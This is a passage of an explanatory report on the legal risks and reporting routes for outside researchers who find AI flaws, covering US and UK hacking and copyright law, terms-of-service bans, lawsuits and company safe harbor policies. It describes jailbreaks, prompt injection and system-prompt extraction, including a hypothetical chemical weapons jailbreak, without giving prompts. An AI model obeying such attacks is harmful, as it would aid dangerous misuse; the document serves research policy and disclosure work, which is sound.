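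A strong complaint can go months without any known action, as the consumer groups' 2025 letter about Grok did. One reason may be that general complaint systems weren't built for AI, as Frazier (2026) argues in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*. Frazier proposes a separate hotline, ideally shared by all 50 states, but warns that its users may not represent the public and that officials would need to screen out fake reports.

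New York City may create something similar on a smaller scale. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a bill to set up an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal. The office would have to "receive, review, and respond to" complaints about uses of AI that break the city's consumer protection laws. That duty to respond is more than California offers the public. But the office could only recommend enforcement or refer the complaint to another agency. The bill was still in committee in June.

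| Route in the United States | Who can report | Status in December 2026 | Must officials respond? | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 portal | Developers and the public | Open | No, and they may leave public reports unreviewed | Pass reports to other authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must report | Starts January 1, 2027 | Unclear for outsiders | Fine developers that break the law |
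| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers must report | Starts in 2027 | Unclear for outsiders | Require audits from 2028 |
| FTC and state attorneys general | Anyone | Open | The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints; state practice varies | Investigate and sue |
| New York City's proposed office | Anyone with a consumer protection complaint | Bill in committee when last recorded in June | Yes, if the bill passes | Recommend enforcement |

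### Britain's separate regulators

British regulators each cover an industry or a type of harm, so a researcher has to work out which law the AI system may have broken. Four of them are the most likely to be relevant:

- **The data protection regulator** takes complaints from people about how organizations use their personal information, and must tell them the outcome.
- **Ofcom** accepts complaints about online services and uses them as evidence, but doesn't rule on individual cases under the Online Safety Act.
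- **The medicines regulator**, the MHRA, lets anyone report a problem with a medical device, including software.
- **The Equality and Human Rights Commission** can investigate unlawful discrimination but chooses which cases to pursue.

Dana's finding doesn't clearly fall within any of their remits. Her jailbreak doesn't expose personal data or discriminate against anyone, and Ofcom may lack jurisdiction over the chatbot, as it did over xAI in the Grok case. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to assess a chemical weapons jailbreak, but it isn't a regulator and can't order the company to fix one. She could still send the institute her evidence and hope its staff raise it with the company.

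A complaint about the medicine assistant has a better chance. If its maker sells it as a tool for working out doses, the MHRA may treat it as a medical device, and the MHRA can act against unsafe devices. If it's a general chatbot that happens to answer medical questions, the company will probably say it never intended the product for medical use.

A parliamentary inquiry found the same kind of gap across AI as a whole. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee concluded that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed will be unable to get redress. It also found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems. A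 complaint may therefore end up with a hospital or employer that can stop using a model but can't fix it.

The committee also noted that people often don't know AI has affected them, and even when they do, it may be unclear why the system produced a particular result. This seriously weakens any arrangement that relies on victims to complain. Outside researchers could help by running the same test hundreds of times, but they usually aren't the victims. Someone who finds bias in a hiring system by sending it invented applications has no personal data at stake and hasn't lost a job, so the regulator may accept the evidence without owing the researcher an answer.

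## Legal risks to researchers who test and publish

In the United States, testing a hiring system with invented applications probably isn't a crime, but companies can still threaten researchers under hacking, copyright and contract law. No prosecutor or AI company seems to have taken an outside researcher to court between 2024 and 2026 for testing an AI system in good faith. However, companies have closed researchers' accounts, and lawsuits over published studies of social networks have lasted years.

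### Computer-crime law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It forbids obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Companies can also sue for damages, but in most cases only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

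The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access, because people do that only when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. It did not decide whether a written rule is enough to put them off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

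Anyone with an account may type into a chatbot, so asking it a forbidden question looks more like Van Buren's search than like a break-in. A company could reply that its safety filter is a technical barrier and that a jailbreak gets past it. In February 2024, OpenAI's lawyers similarly wrote that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" the company's products by prompting ChatGPT to reproduce articles. But OpenAI was defending itself in a copyright case and didn't sue the newspaper for hacking. A company's argument would be stronger if a prompt injection exposed other customers' emails, which are clearly off limits. Dana avoided that problem in her first test by attacking her own account.

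*Sandvig v. Barr* is the best guide to the legal risk of submitting invented job applications. The researchers who brought the case feared prosecution because they planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking those terms would not by itself violate the CFAA.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to find or correct a security flaw and who try to avoid causing harm. The department also said that violating a hiring website's terms by creating fictional accounts was not enough for federal charges.

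The policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it. It may also exclude much AI research. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Prompt injection is plainly a security problem, but a researcher who tests whether a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine would have trouble calling that security research.

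Companies have sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over attacks on AI systems, but the known defendants weren't outside researchers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer keys to get into its AI service and make harmful images. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical. It accused Pathway of getting in with someone else's medical credentials and using prompt injection to extract the assistant's system prompt. The alleged use of other people's keys or credentials gave both companies a simpler argument than they would have against someone who typed a jailbreak into an ordinary account.

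### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no general defense for research in the public interest. Access is unauthorized without consent from whoever controls it, so a company could argue that its terms of use set the limits of that consent. No British court seems to have tested this argument in a case about a jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that many security professionals fear the act because they sometimes need to access a computer without explicit permission.

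The government has promised to change the law. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a legal defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). The government was still reviewing the act in February, when a member of Parliament asked whether the defense would cover research into attackers' methods (Jarvis, 2026, in *Cybersecurity*). In May, the government put the reform into its planned National Security Bill. A spokesperson for CyberUp, which campaigns for the change, told The Record that this was "a genuine turning point".

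The details that emerged a week later were much less generous. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defense would cover only people prosecuted for scanning systems connected to the internet. To qualify, researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real or measuring how serious it was. Companies routinely ask for that proof, so they could easily reject a report that met the legal conditions.

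To use the defense, researchers would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people, or 0.4% of the security workforce, had that accreditation. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said that tying the defense to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

The proposal, as reported in May, would not protect most people who test chatbots, because typing prompts isn't scanning. It also left unclear whether the defense would apply when an AI agent does the testing, although it would require accredited people to do the tests personally. The Home Office said it was still refining the plan.

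For now, researchers depend partly on prosecutors' judgment. One told The Record that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation and confessed this to a senior police officer. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may well be true, but researchers and industry groups say nobody can get insurance or instruct colleagues based on that assurance.

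### Section 1201 and the refused exemption for AI research

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to get around a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even if the person doesn't otherwise infringe copyright. Software is a copyrighted work, so the rule can affect people who study it. A company can sue for $200 to $2,500 per violation without proving its losses. Prosecutors can bring charges only against people who break the rule willfully and for financial gain. Microsoft and OpenEvidence cited section 1201 alongside the CFAA.

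Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One covers good-faith security research, but only on a device the researcher acquired lawfully or on a computer whose owner agrees. Most chatbots run on the company's servers, so this exemption is of little use for testing them without the company's permission.

Researchers therefore asked for a separate exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI, including whether systems produce biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. The Copyright Office heard arguments in April 2024, according to the transcript of its *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), and recommended against the exemption that October. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had supported an exemption similar to the one for security research, according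 to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

Under the test in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), people who want an exemption must show that the ban on breaking digital locks causes their problem. The request failed because Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms". If a company closes a researcher's account, for example, permission to break a digital lock won't bring the account back. Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. Her colleague Suzy Wilson said the office was taking no position on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in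 Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

This reasoning also helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the office's view, typing a jailbreak prompt or opening a new account doesn't by itself violate section 1201. Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis told Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could now use such techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA".

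Ellis's reading is a little too optimistic, because a view expressed in a recommendation protects researchers less than an exemption does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that breaking encryption to study AI for reasons other than security is probably still illegal. Someone who decrypts a phone app to find the hidden instructions behind its medical advice could therefore be at risk, while someone who only asks the app questions probably isn't.

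The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing all existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). According to Gayed's *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026), the security research exemption is among those the office plans to renew. The office is also considering ten groups of new or disputed exemptions. Gayed mentions proposals on captions, smart TVs, video games and repairs, but none on AI trustworthiness research. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents have until February 22, and final replies are due on March 22.

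Winning an exemption would not excuse unauthorized access or breach of contract, as the law firm Tucker Law (2026) points out in *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*.

Courts may also limit how broadly companies can apply section 1201. In July a judge dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, although Google may file it again (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). SerpApi is a business, but researchers who collect many AI outputs also use automated queries.

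### Terms of service, account bans and NDAs

A researcher who tries a jailbreak is more likely to break a contract than a criminal law. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid users to bypass its safety measures, as a jailbreak does. If the company sued for damages, it would usually have to show that the breach had cost it money, but it can close an account without going to court.

The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator would produce near copies of film stills, and posted early results online. Midjourney then banned Southen's account and a replacement account, according to an article that Southen and the AI researcher Gary Marcus published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. The company also added a warning to its terms that trying to violate copyright could lead to legal action or a permanent ban. Southen and Marcus wrote that the change could discourage people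 from testing the product.

In September 2024, OpenAI took the milder step of emailing users who had probed the hidden reasoning of its new o1 model, telling them to stop or risk losing access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, ran an AI bug bounty at Mozilla and said the email came after several jailbreaks. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could learn from it, and it may not have known which users were researchers. But the warning would still have stopped legitimate testing.

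A company can also win a lawsuit against someone who broke its terms of service, even when its hacking claim looks weak. In 2022 a US appeals court found that the analytics firm hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A researcher who sent a few hundred prompts would cause much less measurable loss than hiQ, which had built a business on the data.

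Breaking an NDA is riskier because the contract exists to keep information secret. The company could ask a court to block publication and award damages. NDAs for private jailbreak bounties can cover even flaws that the company has fixed, whereas someone who found the same jailbreak through an ordinary account hasn't promised to keep it secret. No AI company is known to have sued a bounty participant for breaking one of these NDAs, but there is also no public record of how many participants have withheld findings to comply with them.

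### Lawsuits over what researchers publish

In the best-known lawsuit over research of this kind, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 after the nonprofit published studies of hate speech and misinformation on the social network. X said that CCDH had run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, but its legal claims were about how CCDH had collected the data, which X said included scraping posts against its terms of service.

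Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed X's entire lawsuit against the nonprofit CCDH on March 25, 2024. He wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X sought compensation for lost advertising, but advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not because scraping had damaged X's computers. The hacking claim also failed because X had not shown the kind of technical loss that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires.

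Groups including the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, had argued that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). The ruling supports that view, but it doesn't bind other courts, and X appealed. CCDH kept studying X and later published a count of Grok's images.

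In November 2023, the nonprofit Media Matters used an X account to show that the site placed major brands' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X sued, arguing that Media Matters had manipulated its feed to produce those results. An AI company could make a similar argument about a jailbreak, which is designed to get an answer that ordinary users rarely see. Researchers can weaken this objection by publishing how they ran the test and how often it worked, though publishing the full method of a dangerous jailbreak creates other problems.

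X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 a US appeals court let those cases continue because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on its defense. Legal costs could ruin a graduate student long before a judge decided whether the claim had merit.

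No AI company is known to have followed X's example. There is no public sign that Mindgard or Pliny the Liberator received a legal threat after going public. Cursor and Anthropic both had reasons to avoid court, because a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the flaw and the researchers could have asked for internal records about how the company handled it.

### Material that is illegal to possess

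Good intentions offer researchers the least legal protection when a test produces sexual images of children. Under US federal law, someone charged with possessing such images has a defense if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That might protect a user who got one by accident, but not a researcher who needs dozens of results to measure how often a safeguard fails. The defense also applies only to possessing the images, not to making them.

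In Britain, the law on indecent images of children also covers realistic computer-generated ones. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-safety organizations test whether models can produce such images. The government recognized that existing law made this testing difficult even for AI companies. The proposal would not cover independent researchers who lack approval.

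Researchers can sometimes avoid handling child abuse images. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for them in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators, by comparing digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images. Child-protection organizations confirmed the matches. This method can't identify newly generated images because their fingerprints aren't on file.

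Collecting or sharing text can also be a crime. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it illegal to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb. Academic research and journalism can count as reasonable excuses, but a hobbyist might find it harder to prove one. US law is narrower. Under the main federal law on bomb-making and similar instructions, prosecutors must show that the person sharing them intended a violent crime or knew that the recipient did.

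### How common threats are, and how many researchers fear them

Southen's ban and Figueroa's warning are among the few public cases of named people who had tested AI systems. X's block on AlgorithmWatch is a less direct example, because the group was studying posts on the site. By comparison, volunteers who track legal threats against security researchers working on ordinary software have recorded dozens over the years.

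OpenAI has subpoenaed critics, though not over testing. In 2025, it subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits in its court fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena at home during dinner. OpenAI requested his private messages about a California AI bill. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. Researchers who publish could receive similar demands, even in lawsuits that have nothing to do with them.

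These few cases probably understate the problem. Researchers who receive a threatening letter may delete their work and say nothing, and companies seldom explain why they close accounts. But millions of people try jailbreaks, many of them openly on social media, so routine lawsuits would be hard to hide.

Fear of legal action could keep researchers quiet even when lawsuits are rare. The most useful figure comes from a survey of more than 400 researchers in ordinary software security, which a working group convened by the NTIA published in December 2016. In that survey, 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent researchers in general. The survey also predates both *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy, which should have reduced the fear somewhat.

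In Britain, CyberUp and the trade association techUK reported in 2020 that four in five security professionals worried about breaking the law while investigating threats or vulnerabilities. Both groups wanted to reform the Computer Misuse Act. The figure doesn't measure how many professionals abandoned projects because of the law.

No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to exist. The Knight Institute's policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, writes that many of them don't report flaws, and blames the lack of legal protection and of a good way to distribute findings. Her explanation is plausible, but without figures nobody can say how many researchers keep quiet because they fear being sued. Some may do so because they expect the company to ignore them.

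### A rejected jailbreak, from first prompt to publication

Suppose Dana lives in the United States, found her chemical weapons jailbreak through an ordinary account, and hasn't signed an NDA. After the company rejects her report, she publishes a description of the problem and her success rate, but not the prompt.

The prompts probably didn't violate the CFAA, because she used a text box that was open to her. The Copyright Office's view suggests that they didn't violate section 1201 either. They did break the company's terms, so the company could close her account the same day.

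A researcher's legal position would get worse if the company told her to stop and she opened another account. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled that a company called Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. It's unclear how the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren* affects that ruling, but ignoring an explicit order to stay away is riskier than violating the terms of service. If she sent thousands of automated prompts, the company could also claim the resulting costs as damages.

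In the United States, a researcher who keeps a jailbroken chatbot's answer is unlikely to be committing a crime if she has no violent purpose. If she publishes her findings, the company could sue for defamation, but it would have to show that she made a false statement of fact. "The jailbreak worked in 9 of 10 trials" is easier to defend than "the company doesn't care if people die". Leaving out the jailbreak prompt also helps show that she was trying to avoid harm.

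Her legal risk also depends on where she takes the report after the rejection:

| Route | Effect on Dana's legal risk |
|---|---|
| Second review or an executive | Little change, but demanding money in return for silence could be extortion |
| CERT/CC | Little change; it gives the company her name unless she objects |
| Journalist | The news outlet could also face a lawsuit and may have lawyers, but she loses control over what it prints |
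| Her own post without the prompt | Account ban, and possible contract or defamation claims |
| Her own post with the full prompt | The same claims, with a weaker case that she acted in good faith |
| Regulator | Low risk if her complaint is truthful, though the company may learn her name |

Most of these answers would change if the researcher had signed an NDA. Describing the jailbreak to a journalist or on her own website could then breach it, even if what she said was true. She might still be able to tell a regulator, since US courts often refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from reporting possible crimes to the government. But she couldn't count on that protection, because the jailbreak may not involve a crime.

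## Safe harbor policies and what they promise

Dana's jailbreak broke the company's terms of use, so the company could close her account and perhaps sue her. A safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules, would make a lawsuit less likely. But leading AI developers wrote their safe harbors mainly for security research. None is known to have adopted the broader version HackerOne released for AI in January 2026, and even that version doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

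### What a company can promise

A company can give up only its own legal claims. US hacking law depends largely on whether a computer's owner authorized the access, so a safe harbor usually declares good-faith research authorized. It may also waive terms of use that forbid the research and promise not to bring a copyright claim for bypassing technical protections.

A company's safe harbor promise doesn't bind prosecutors, who can still bring charges. In a hacking case, written permission from the computer's owner would make the charges hard to prove. Such permission wouldn't help someone charged with possessing sexual images of children.

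A company's safe harbor policy doesn't bind other companies either. If Dana tests an assistant that runs on another developer's model, the assistant's maker can't stop that developer from suing her. GitHub, which hosts software projects and makes the AI coding assistant Copilot, partly addresses this in its bug bounty terms. It passes details of a report to another affected company only after telling the researcher and getting that company's commitment not to sue. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission.

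### Protection from lawsuits and from account bans

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbor would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from bans, or at least give researchers a fair way to appeal them. Both would cover tests for anything a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and hateful or false output.

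If the company made only the legal promise, it could still close Dana's account on the day of her first test. She would be safe from a lawsuit but couldn't repeat the test or check whether a later change had fixed the flaw. With both promises, she could appeal, show her dated report and get the account back if a review found she had acted in good faith.

Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned, was one of the paper's authors. The team also knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check those cases. The team found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven developers: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

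Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that a company must not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. A judge is more neutral than the company, but few students could afford a court case.

In 2025 a group of 34 authors returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarize its three recommendations:

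- Researchers should file standardized flaw reports, following a checklist for good-faith testing.
- Companies should protect researchers and set up programs that accept safety flaws as well as security ones.
- A new coordination center should pass reports to everyone affected.

To simplify disputes over good faith, the group also proposed that a company refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement, the published rules for testers. This is more practical because it concerns conduct rather than motives. The company would have to point to a rule Dana had broken, and she wouldn't have to prove that she meant well. But the company writes those rules, and a rule against publishing without permission could make the protection nearly useless after a rejection.

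In response to an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the proposal's team thought it was still unclear which activities qualified. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer yet offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection.

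### HackerOne's AI safe harbor, clause by clause

HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy on good-faith security research applied to AI. Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that, without further guidance, the industry needed to do the groundwork itself. On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text any of its customers can adopt. It lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations it followed.

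HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* authorizes good-faith AI research and protects it from legal action by a company that adopts the statement. It covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported to the company while its program is active. A researcher who goes straight to a newspaper therefore gets no protection. The protection still applies if the company rejects the report.

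Next, the company exempts the research from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. This exemption is essential for research on jailbreaks, which those policies usually forbid. It applies only "on a limited basis", which the statement doesn't define.

The company also promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. That should rule out the company's own claims under the DMCA. If someone else sues, the company will state that the research was in good faith, but only if the researcher asks and the company has the information. It doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer.

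The definition of good-faith research is the biggest change from HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022. The older text protects people who access a computer "solely" to test for or correct a security flaw. The AI version drops "solely" and also covers testing for an "unintended outcome". That would include an assistant recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, which isn't a security flaw. Dropping "solely" helps academics who want to publish and firms such as Mindgard that gain customers from their findings.

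Researchers must still try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make AI safer or more secure. The statement lists conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, or copying a system to build a competing product. Researchers who are unsure should ask the company before they test.

The statement doesn't cover account bans, publication or who settles a dispute. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, does address disputes. It says that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that the two sides should look to best practices if they can't agree. It also says that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively. These are good rules, but they aren't in the statement that companies adopt, so a researcher might struggle to hold a company to them.

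Adopting the statement also doesn't change what a program covers. A company could promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still refuse to accept reports about them.

### Which companies offer protection

HackerOne named no adopters at the launch and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. In the record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026, the fields for both of HackerOne's safe harbors are blank. OpenAI runs its main bounty on Bugcrowd, so it has no HackerOne page for that bounty where it could display the badge, but it could make the same promises in its own policy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

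HackerOne enables the older safe harbor by default for new programs, while companies have to choose the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 171 programs with the older version among 590 on the platform, or 29%. pwnkit, which makes an automated hacking tool, didn't publish its data. Its post is dated May 6 but describes a May 11 rule change as if it had already happened. The count covers companies of all kinds and leaves out those with their own safe harbors. No comparable figure for AI vendors seems to exist.

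Anthropic, which uses its own wording, promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues criticized Anthropic and Meta for reserving "sole discretion" to judge good faith, and Anthropic still does so in its 2026 rules. But it generally presumes good faith in people who follow the rules, and it promises that later changes to the policy won't apply to vulnerabilities researchers have already disclosed. It doesn't waive its terms of use or protect accounts, and it is unclear whether the safe harbor covers jailbreaks, which the bounty excludes.

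OpenAI's 2024 extension goes further by naming model safety, but the word "academic" could exclude someone like David Kuszmar, who found his ChatGPT jailbreak as a freelancer. GitHub is more forgiving of mistakes, promising not to sue or notify law enforcement over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy.

IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition of good faith as HackerOne's older text, but adds that researchers must design their tests to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". This is reasonable if harm to IBM means damage to computers. If it also means damage to IBM's reputation, a researcher could lose protection for planning to publish an embarrassing result.

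### What researchers promise in return

The conditions researchers agree to come mostly from software security. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies. They keep the details of the flaws private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

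Some of these rules fit AI poorly. Anthropic tells researchers not to use tools that generate substantial traffic, which makes sense for tests that could knock a website offline. But measuring how often an assistant recommends a dangerous dose may take thousands of automated questions. pwnkit found that 131 of the 590 HackerOne programs banned automated testing, another 198 discouraged or limited it, and only two explicitly allowed it. These figures are rough because pwnkit sorted the policies with a keyword search. Still, a researcher could lose safe harbor protection by gathering the evidence needed to get a company to take a behavioral flaw seriously.

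Organizations that test AI systems have started writing their own commitments. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its August 2026 policy to meet that requirement, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also builds on AEF-1.

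Transluce treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioral flaws. It generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first. If the product is publicly available, Transluce won't stay silent for more than 60 days unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the vulnerability and both sides agree to wait. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same vulnerability.

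For behavioral flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public. A chemical weapons jailbreak calls for a private warning, because publishing the method could help an attacker. An AI assistant that gives patients the wrong dose of a medicine may call for immediate publication, because patients can then stop relying on it and attackers gain almost nothing.

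This distinction is sensible, but it relies on Transluce's judgment of what a developer can fix, which is hard to assess from outside. A developer that learns of a flaw from the news might also see the lack of warning as bad faith.

Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It may also keep some of its attack prompts secret so it can later test whether the developer fixed the underlying flaw or only blocked the published examples. When a developer gives Transluce special access under an NDA, Transluce may be unable to follow its policy because of the agreement.

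Transluce may give no advance warning to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a practical reason to offer a safe harbor, since it may give them time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. An individual could adopt the same rule, but companies have more reason to care when the evaluator publishes regularly.

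### When the company rejects the report

Suppose Dana has followed every rule, and the company closes her report of a chemical weapons jailbreak as out of scope. She then wants to tell a journalist or a regulator that the jailbreak exists, without sharing the prompt.

Under HackerOne's AI statement, the rejection wouldn't end the researcher's protection, because she reported the flaw and acted in good faith. Going to a journalist wouldn't clearly end it either. But the statement protects her research, not everything she later publishes about it, so the company could still sue her for defamation. The company might also have a separate rule on publication, and it's unclear whether breaking it would end her safe harbor protection.

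Anthropic's rules would leave Dana more exposed, because they ban revealing a vulnerability to "a third party" or the public without written confirmation. The rules make no exception for regulators. If she spoke to a regulator or a journalist without that confirmation, Anthropic could decide that she had broken the policy and lost its protection.

She could reply that the secrecy rule applies only to vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic had decided her finding wasn't one. Project Zero reasons similarly when it publishes bugs that companies have dismissed. But Anthropic's safe harbor also covers only research into vulnerabilities, so if the secrecy rule doesn't cover her jailbreak, the safe harbor may not either.

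Transluce's 60-day limit could expire while it was still waiting for written confirmation from Anthropic, which has no deadline to give it. Transluce would then have to break its own policy or risk losing the safe harbor. The 2024 proposal avoids this conflict because confidentiality ends after a period agreed in advance.

| After the report | Anthropic's bounty rules | HackerOne's AI statement | 2024 proposal |
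|---|---|---|---|
| Company rejects it | Unclear for jailbreaks | Still protected from a lawsuit | Still protected from a lawsuit |
| Researcher tells the press without permission | Protection probably lost | Testing probably still protected | Protected after the agreed period |
| Researcher tells a regulator without permission | Protection probably lost | Testing probably still protected | Unclear before the period ends |
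| Company closes the account | No promise | No promise | Right to appeal |

No AI company is known to have withdrawn a safe harbor because a researcher went to the press or a regulator, so these readings are untested. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking the company in writing, before they publish, which rule it thinks publication would break. If that message sounds like a threat, they could lose the protection. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI would deny safe harbor to anyone who used threats or other pressure to get a response. Telling the company the planned publication date is different from demanding money for silence, but a company that is the sole judge of good faith could treat the two alike.

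### Misuse disguised as research

Companies ban jailbreaks partly to deter people who want to do harm, and someone caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects people based on how they acted, not on whether they call themselves researchers. If a later review found that someone had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules, the company could still take action against them.

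This answer is convincing for lawsuits. Someone planning a chemical attack is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract claim, so the company loses little by giving up that claim. But the threat of a lawsuit may put off honest researchers. Longpre et al. heard from colleagues that fear of repercussions could push people toward milder topics, although they based this on informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such research.

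Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because a user acting in bad faith might get harmful instructions while the company investigates. The 2024 paper proposes two solutions, one of which is to let universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and give them access through the organization's own account keys. The company could then trace any misuse to the organization, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

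The other option is to let the company suspend a researcher's account first and review the case afterwards, with published criteria and a right of appeal. That seems safer for research on weapons, because the company can stop the conversation at once. It would be excessive for a researcher asking an assistant about medicine doses, whose questions look much like any other user's.

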